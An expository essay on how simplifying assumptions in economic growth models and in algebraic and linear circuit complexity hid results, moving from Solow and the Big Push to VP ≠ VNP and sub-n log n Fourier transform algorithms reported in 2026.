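Solow applied the rule to the leading theory of growth, which Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had developed separately in 1939 and 1946. In their model, each unit of output needs a units of capital and b units of labour, and neither can replace the other. If K is capital and L is labour, output is

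Y = min(K/a, L/b).

People save a fraction s of their income, and the savings become new capital, so capital grows at the rate s/a while it is the scarcer input. The labour force grows at the rate n, and nothing in the model makes the two rates equal.

Harrod and Domar seemed to have shown that an economy can grow steadily only by luck. Suppose people save 12% of income and each unit of yearly output needs 4 units of capital. Capital then grows at 3% a year. If the labour force also grows at 3%, the number of jobs keeps pace. If it grows at 4%, about 38% of workers have no job after 50 years. If it grows at 2%, labour becomes the scarce input, and in the long run a third of the capital stands idle.

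Solow kept all their other assumptions but let firms vary the amount of capital per worker. One way to do this is with the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Capital per worker, r, then changes at the rate

dr/dt = s r^α − n r.

The first term is new capital per worker, and the second is the capital needed to equip new workers. When r is small the first term is larger and r rises, and when r is large the second is larger and r falls. The economy settles where the two are equal, which is where the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, is s/n. In the example, if the labour force grows at 4%, K/Y falls from 4 to 3 and capital grows at 12%/3 = 4%. If the labour force grows at 2%, K/Y rises to 6 and capital grows at 2%. Everyone has a job in both cases. If α is 1/3, output per worker ends up about 13% lower when the labour force grows at 4% than when it grows at 3%.

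The knife-edge therefore came from the fixed proportions, and even limited substitution would remove it. If firms can vary the ratio of capital to output only between 3 and 6, the same economy can still adjust to any labour force growth rate between 2% and 4%.

To find out whether an assumption is crucial, a theorist has to know what happens without it. Solow could do this because economists already had good tools for studying substitution. But he also assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, and called this the natural assumption for a theory of growth. Development economists were arguing at the time that poor countries stayed poor because this assumption was false, but nobody could solve a model without it.

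### How increasing returns went missing

Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes what happened to an argument Paul Rosenstein-Rodan made in 1943. Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 underemployed farm workers into a new shoe factory. The factory would probably fail on its own, because its workers would spend most of their wages on things other than shoes. But if many industries built factories at once, the workers in each would buy what the others made, and all the factories might succeed. For about 15 years this was an influential explanation of why some countries industrialised and others did not.

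Rosenstein-Rodan's argument depends on increasing returns, because otherwise the owner could build a small shoe factory for the existing market. Until about 1975, economists could model a whole economy only under perfect competition, in which firms cannot influence prices and each price equals marginal cost. A factory with a large fixed cost and a constant marginal cost would always lose money at that price. Its owner must be able to charge more, but economists had no general theory of how a few large firms set prices. As standards of rigour rose, editors stopped accepting arguments with this gap. Krugman thinks Rosenstein-Rodan's paper would have been unpublishable by 1970.

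Krugman compares this to what happened to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, along with people whose mouths were in their stomachs. Mapmakers relied on travellers' reports, many of them second- or third-hand. Over the next three centuries they drew the coastline more and more accurately, but they stopped accepting such reports, so real cities and rivers disappeared from the interior along with the monsters. Explorers filled the gap only in the nineteenth century.

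In development economics, tractability seems to have mattered more than evidence in determining which ideas survived. Arthur Lewis argued that poor countries had surplus farm labour that could move into industry at little cost. Krugman considers the evidence for this weak and the idea less interesting than Rosenstein-Rodan's, but Lewis had left out economies of scale, so other economists could model his idea and wrote a great many papers about it. Albert Hirschman and Gunnar Myrdal rejected formal models on principle. Their books were popular at first, but by the time Krugman studied economics in the 1970s, such work seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless", and a view of development based on constant returns had begun to shape policy through the World Bank and other institutions.

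### How they came back

In 1977 Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published a model of monopolistic competition that made increasing returns tractable. Each firm makes its own variety of a product, and there are so many firms that each can ignore its effect on the rest. The model therefore doesn't need to describe how large rivals respond to one another. In the version economists use most often, a 1% price rise always reduces a firm's sales by about σ%. The most profitable price is then σ/(σ − 1) times marginal cost, and new firms enter until profits fall to zero. If σ is 5, the fixed cost is 100 and each unit costs 1 to make, the price is 1.25. Each firm makes 400 units, because a margin of 0.25 on 400 units exactly covers the fixed cost.

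Economists used this model to study trade between similar countries, and later growth. It brought back increasing returns but excluded one of their main effects, which is that firms grow and produce at lower cost in a larger market, as Rosenstein-Rodan's factories were supposed to do. If the market doubles in size, the model predicts twice as many firms, each still making 400 units. Consumers gain more variety, but the cost per unit doesn't fall.

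Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used a different device in their 1989 model of Rosenstein-Rodan's idea, which economists call the Big Push. In the model, anyone can make each good by traditional methods, at one unit per worker. One firm per good can also build a factory, which needs F workers to run at all and c more for each unit. If the firm charged more than 1, traditional producers would undercut it, so the price is always 1. To persuade workers to move, the factory has to pay them w times the traditional wage, where w is greater than 1.

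In Krugman's simplified version, consumers divide their spending equally between the goods. Suppose there are 100 workers per good, F is 40 and c is 0.4. Without factories, the economy makes 100 units of each good. A single factory also sells about 100 units, because it is too small to affect total income. It needs 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 80 workers. If every industry has a factory, each factory employs 100 workers. The fixed requirement takes 40 of them, and the other 60 produce 60/0.4 = 150 units. The table shows the resulting profits, in units of the traditional wage.

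| Modern wage, w | Profit of a single factory | Profit per factory if every industry has one | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 − 96 = 4 | 150 − 120 = 30 | The economy industrialises |
| 1.4 | 100 − 112 = −12 | 150 − 140 = 10 | Either outcome can last |
| 1.6 | 100 − 128 = −28 | 150 − 160 = −10 | The economy stays traditional |

When w is 1.4, nobody wants to build the first factory, although all the owners would profit if they built together. Sales of each good rise as more industries modernise, but a factory breaks even only when it sells about 127 units, and sales reach that level only once three quarters of the industries have factories.

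We can test each assumption as Solow recommended. If F is zero, both conditions reduce to wc being less than 1, so a factory makes money on its own exactly when it would make money alongside others, and the trap disappears. It also disappears if w is 1, since both conditions then require F to be less than 100(1 − c). In this model the trap needs both a fixed requirement and a wage premium, so an economist who assumed constant returns could not have found it with any choice of numbers. With these figures, the trap exists only if w is between 1.25 and 1.5, so we would have to measure wages and costs to find out whether a real country is in one.

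### Krugman's defence of modelling

Krugman concludes that economists were right to insist on models, even though doing so made them forget something true. He compares the Big Push model to an experiment by the meteorologist Dave Fultz, who put water in a dish-pan on a slowly rotating turntable and heated the rim. The dish had no mountains, oceans or seasons, but the water formed steady currents like the trade winds, shifting eddies like storms and a fast stream like the jet stream. The main patterns of the weather therefore don't depend on the details that Fultz left out.

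Krugman also argues that there is no real alternative to models. People who reject them usually rely on metaphors, which are simplified models that nobody has checked. Before 1989, many economists thought the Big Push was nonsense, because a rational firm would adopt any better technology. Many non-economists thought it needed a complicated mixture of culture, ignorance and bad institutions. Both were wrong, since the Big Push can occur in a model whose owners are rational and fully informed. Krugman thinks a temporary loss of knowledge may be unavoidable. Weather forecasters neglected folk wisdom about clouds while they learned to measure wind and pressure, until Norwegian scientists showed in 1919 that cloud shapes help to predict storms.

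The history only partly supports the claim that the loss was unavoidable. Krugman points out that the Big Push model takes three pages, two equations and one diagram, and that someone could apparently have written it in 1955, so a lack of mathematics was not the only obstacle. Krugman suggests that another was a division among economists. Those who liked simple models were still busy with perfect competition, while those who saw the importance of scale disliked simple models. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny could also formalise the idea only because Rosenstein-Rodan had published it in words. Krugman advises modellers to look for neglected ideas of this kind but admits he can't think of any, which suggests that people who have learned a subject under a restriction may be the worst placed to notice what it leaves out.

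### Circuits that only add and multiply

Computer scientists adopted a restriction for similar reasons when they could not settle whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of the question that might be easier to answer.

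An algebraic circuit starts with variables and constants, and each step adds or multiplies two earlier results. Its size is the number of steps. Because it can reuse results and never has to write out the full formula, a small circuit can compute a very long polynomial. For example,

(x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂) … (x₅₀ + y₅₀)

has about 10¹⁵ terms when multiplied out, but a circuit needs only 50 additions and 49 multiplications.

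Valiant's class VP contains the families of polynomials whose number of variables, degree and circuit size all grow polynomially. VNP contains the families that we can write by summing VP polynomials over every 0/1 setting of some extra variables. Such a sum may have exponentially many terms, and Valiant asked whether a polynomial-size circuit can always compute it.

The standard examples are the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, we choose one entry from each row, never two from the same column, and multiply them. The permanent is the sum of all n! such products, and the determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted. The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged,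 so we can clear entries until only the diagonal matters. The permanent lacks this property. Valiant proved that the permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in VNP, so VP equals VNP only if the permanent has small circuits.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs that it does not. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that the n × n permanent needs circuits of size at least

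2^(k(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant k. Since n^d is 2^(d log n), this eventually exceeds every polynomial, but only slowly. If k were 1, it would overtake n¹⁰ only when n passed 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come with versions that a computer has checked in Lean.

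The proofs also settle a narrower question that researchers had hoped to answer first. We can write the 2 × 2 permanent as a determinant by changing the sign of b. For larger permanents, the matrix in the determinant has to be bigger, and Valiant asked how much bigger. Researchers in Geometric Complexity Theory had tried for decades to show that its size must grow faster than any polynomial. This now follows from the result about circuits, because a polynomial-size determinant would give a polynomial-size circuit. Neither proof used their methods. The outcome fits Pólya's observation that a more ambitious problem can be easier to solve.

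### What this implies for P and NP

VP ≠ VNP does not imply that P and NP are different, which was still an open question at the start of December 2026. The natural counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary computers concerns #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. It states that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot solve all these problems if the longest chain of gates grows only like (log n)². This is weaker than the statement that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits of any depth, but Computational Complexity explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even the weaker statement.

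The gap exists because ordinary computers can read the digits of numbers as well as add and multiply them. The determinant and the permanent of a matrix of whole numbers differ only in the signs of their terms, and changing the sign of a whole number changes a sum by an even amount, so the two are either both even or both odd. A computer can therefore find the last binary digit of a permanent quickly by calculating the determinant. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant −2 and permanent 10, which both end in 0 in binary. An algebraic circuit over the real numbers has no step that extracts a digit. The theorem applies only to methods that work for every real number, so it doesn't exclude a fast method that uses the digits of particular numbers.

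Fortnow gives another reason to think algebraic circuits may be much weaker. Suppose we want to know whether a circuit ever outputs anything but zero. If the circuit is algebraic and computes a polynomial of degree d, we can try random whole numbers between 1 and M as inputs. If the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, each trial gives zero with probability at most d/M, which is 1% if d is 100 and M is 10,000. A few trials are usually enough. The same question about an ordinary circuit, even a simple one with a layer of ORs feeding into an AND, is NP-complete.

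Peter Bürgisser proved an implication in the other direction in 2000. Assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, he showed that if VP equalled VNP over the complex numbers, every NP problem would have polynomial-size circuits. A proof that VP equals VNP would therefore have been surprising for ordinary computation too. The proof that they differ removes that possibility but leaves the original question open.

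Aaronson's estimates give a rough idea of how much evidence this provides. The proof of VP ≠ VNP raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% after AI models refuted a stronger conjecture, that a standard NP problem takes exponential time. Fortnow thinks a resolution of P versus NP is still far out of reach, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote a day later that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels close.

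### A lower bound for the Fourier transform

Lower bounds for the discrete Fourier transform show what can happen when someone does lift a restriction. The transform turns n samples of a signal, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, into the strengths of n frequencies:

yⱼ = Σ(k) ζ^(jk) xₖ, where ζ = e^(2πi/n).

Calculating each output separately takes about n² operations for n samples. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half in the same way, and combines the results. This takes about n log₂ n operations. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

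Theorists use linear circuits to study whether anything faster exists. Each step, or gate, computes αu + βv from two values u and v that are already available. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern gave a short proof that about n log n gates are necessary if no coefficient α or β is larger than 1 in absolute value.

Every value in the circuit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so we can represent it by a row of n weights. After t gates, let D(t) be the largest absolute determinant of any matrix made from n of the available rows. At the start, the only rows are those of the inputs themselves, which form the identity matrix, so D(0) = 1. Now a gate adds the row αu + βv. A determinant is linear in each of its rows, so a determinant that includes the new row equals α times one with u in its place plus β times one with v in its place. Neither of these can exceed D(t), and neither coefficient can exceed 1,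 so

D(t + 1) ≤ 2D(t).

After S gates the largest determinant is therefore at most 2^S. The rows of the Fourier matrix are at right angles to one another and each has length √n, so its determinant has absolute value (√n)ⁿ = n^(n/2). A circuit that computes all its rows must satisfy 2^S ≥ n^(n/2), or

S ≥ ½ n log₂ n.

For a million samples this is about 10 million gates, half as many as the FFT uses.

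The restriction on coefficients looked reasonable. Bürgisser and Lotz defended it in *Lower Bounds on the Bounded Coefficient Complexity of Bilinear Maps* because the FFT and the algorithms built on it use only small constants. They also cited Bernard Chazelle's argument that bounding coefficients is much the same as storing numbers with finite precision. Known algorithms supported the restriction for a long time. Josh Alman's *Kronecker Products, Low-Depth Circuits, and Matrix Rigidity* (2021) notes that every earlier circuit for the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that uses only plus and minus signs, had coefficients no larger than 1.

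### The faster algorithm of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for the discrete Fourier transform that takes slightly fewer than n log n operations, and online contributors soon improved it. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) reduced the count to about n(log n)^0.99698. The advance was only theoretical. Even ignoring constant factors, the number of samples would need more than 10⁹⁹ digits for the algorithm to take half as many operations as the FFT.

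On 24 November OpenAI proved almost the full answer. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that a constant times n√(log n) gates are necessary, and that n(log n)^(½+ε) are enough for any ε above zero. The faster construction starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which is a product of many operations that each multiply by 1 or −1. A polynomial of degree about the square root of the number of operations gives the exact result in almost every position, and the algorithm corrects the remaining positions separately.

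A simpler case suggests where the square root comes from. Suppose 100 coins are tossed, and the answer is 1 if the number of tails is even and −1 if it is odd. A polynomial that gives the right answer for every number of tails from 0 to 100 needs a degree close to 100. But about 96% of the time the number is between 40 and 60, and a polynomial of degree 20 can give the right answer for those 21 numbers. With four times as many coins, the typical range is only twice as wide, so the degree needed to cover it only about doubles.

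Morgenstern's theorem is still true, so the new circuits must break its restriction. If coefficients may be as large as c, each gate multiplies the largest determinant by at most 2c, and the bound becomes

S ≥ n log₂ n / (2 log₂ 2c).

A circuit with n√(log₂ n) gates therefore needs some coefficient of at least about 2^(½√(log₂ n) − 1). This minimum grows without limit as n increases, but it is only about 2.4 for a million samples. Yao and Liu say openly that the earlier algorithm's coefficients also have "unrestricted magnitude". The bound for small coefficients never applied to the faster algorithm.

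The change may be less drastic than it sounds, because large coefficients do not necessarily make a calculation sensitive to small errors. Mathematicians often divide the Fourier transform by √n to preserve the total size of the signal. Ailon (2013) pointed out in *A Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation in a Linear Model* that the determinant of this version is 1, so Morgenstern's argument gives no useful bound for it. Yet the two versions differ only in scale, and multiplying each of the n outputs by √n converts this version back to the original. With large coefficients, this takes one gate per output. With coefficients of at most 1, the circuit has to double each output repeatedly, which takes ½ log₂ n gates per output and ½ n log₂ n in total, exactly Morgenstern's bound. His bound may therefore reflect only the gates needed to make the numbers larger.

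Consistent with this explanation, Bürgisser and Lotz showed that n log n bounds still hold if a circuit may use coefficients of any size in up to (1 − ε)n multiplications, for any fixed ε > 0. With n such multiplications, the circuit could rescale every output.

Researchers had looked for bounds that do not depend on scale. In *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation*, Ailon (2014) proved that, for a restricted kind of circuit, every scaling of the transform needs at least about (n log n)/R operations, where R is a condition number that limits how much the calculation can magnify relative errors. A circuit of that kind with n√(log n) gates would need R of at least about √(log n), which is 4.5 for a million samples. This is a mild requirement, and it doesn't show how sensitive the new circuits are to errors. Maier warns that their constants may be huge or numerically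 delicate. The saving for a million samples is also at most a factor of four or five before constants are counted, and the model ignores data movement, so engineers have little reason to replace the FFT.

The lower bound may matter more to theorists. Since Valiant's work in the 1970s, nobody had proved, without restricting the circuits, that a specific linear transform needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates. The new bound of about n√(log n) holds for circuits with any coefficients and any arrangement of gates, even if the output is wrong by a matrix of low rank plus a small number of other errors.

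The conclusion that matrix multiplication takes more than about n² operations, by contrast, survived when a similar restriction was lifted. In 2002 Ran Raz proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least about n² log n operations if the coefficients are bounded. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has now shown the true count to be about n^(9/4), with no such restriction. Raz's bound was therefore far too low, even for bounded coefficients. Alman had observed in 2021 that matrix multiplication in fewer than n² log n operations would also have produced a Fourier transform faster than n log n. The new result rules out that route, but a different method produced the faster transform.

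### Which results survived

The form of a result gives some idea of whether it will survive. A proof that some case has a property still holds when theorists widen the class, because the case is still in it, but a claim that every case has the property can be refuted by one new case. The Big Push model is a result of the first kind, since it shows that an economy can get stuck. So is the FFT, which computes the transform in n log n steps whatever else theorists allow. Morgenstern's bound and the knife-edge are results of the second kind, and both failed for the wider class. The statement that every circuit for the permanent is large could fail in the same way for ordinary computers.

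| Restriction | Conclusion | Without the restriction | Time until someone lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions of capital and labour | Steady growth is a matter of luck | False when firms can substitute enough | 17 years, from Harrod's paper to Solow's |
| Constant returns to scale | Profitable technology will spread by itself | False for some wages and costs | About 30 years, from the late 1950s to 1989 |
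| Coefficients of at most 1 | The Fourier transform needs about n log n gates | False, but it needs about n√(log n) | 53 years, from 1973 to 2026 |
| Only addition and multiplication | The permanent needs more than polynomial size | Unknown for ordinary circuits | Not yet lifted |

The restriction on coefficients lasted longest, but it probably misled specialists least. Morgenstern's theorem stated the restriction, and Valiant was already studying circuits without it in 1976. Many people expected n log n to be the right answer for those circuits too, but they knew they had no proof. Ailon's observation about scale was a further warning, which anyone could have found in the step of Morgenstern's proof that uses the restriction. That step concerns the size of a determinant, which changes when we rescale the outputs, although rescaling has little to do with how hard the transform is.

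Development economists had no such theorem to inspect, because nobody had proved that poor countries could not get stuck in poverty. Economists had stopped writing papers in which this could happen, and a student who read only the models of the 1970s would have found no mention of the possibility.
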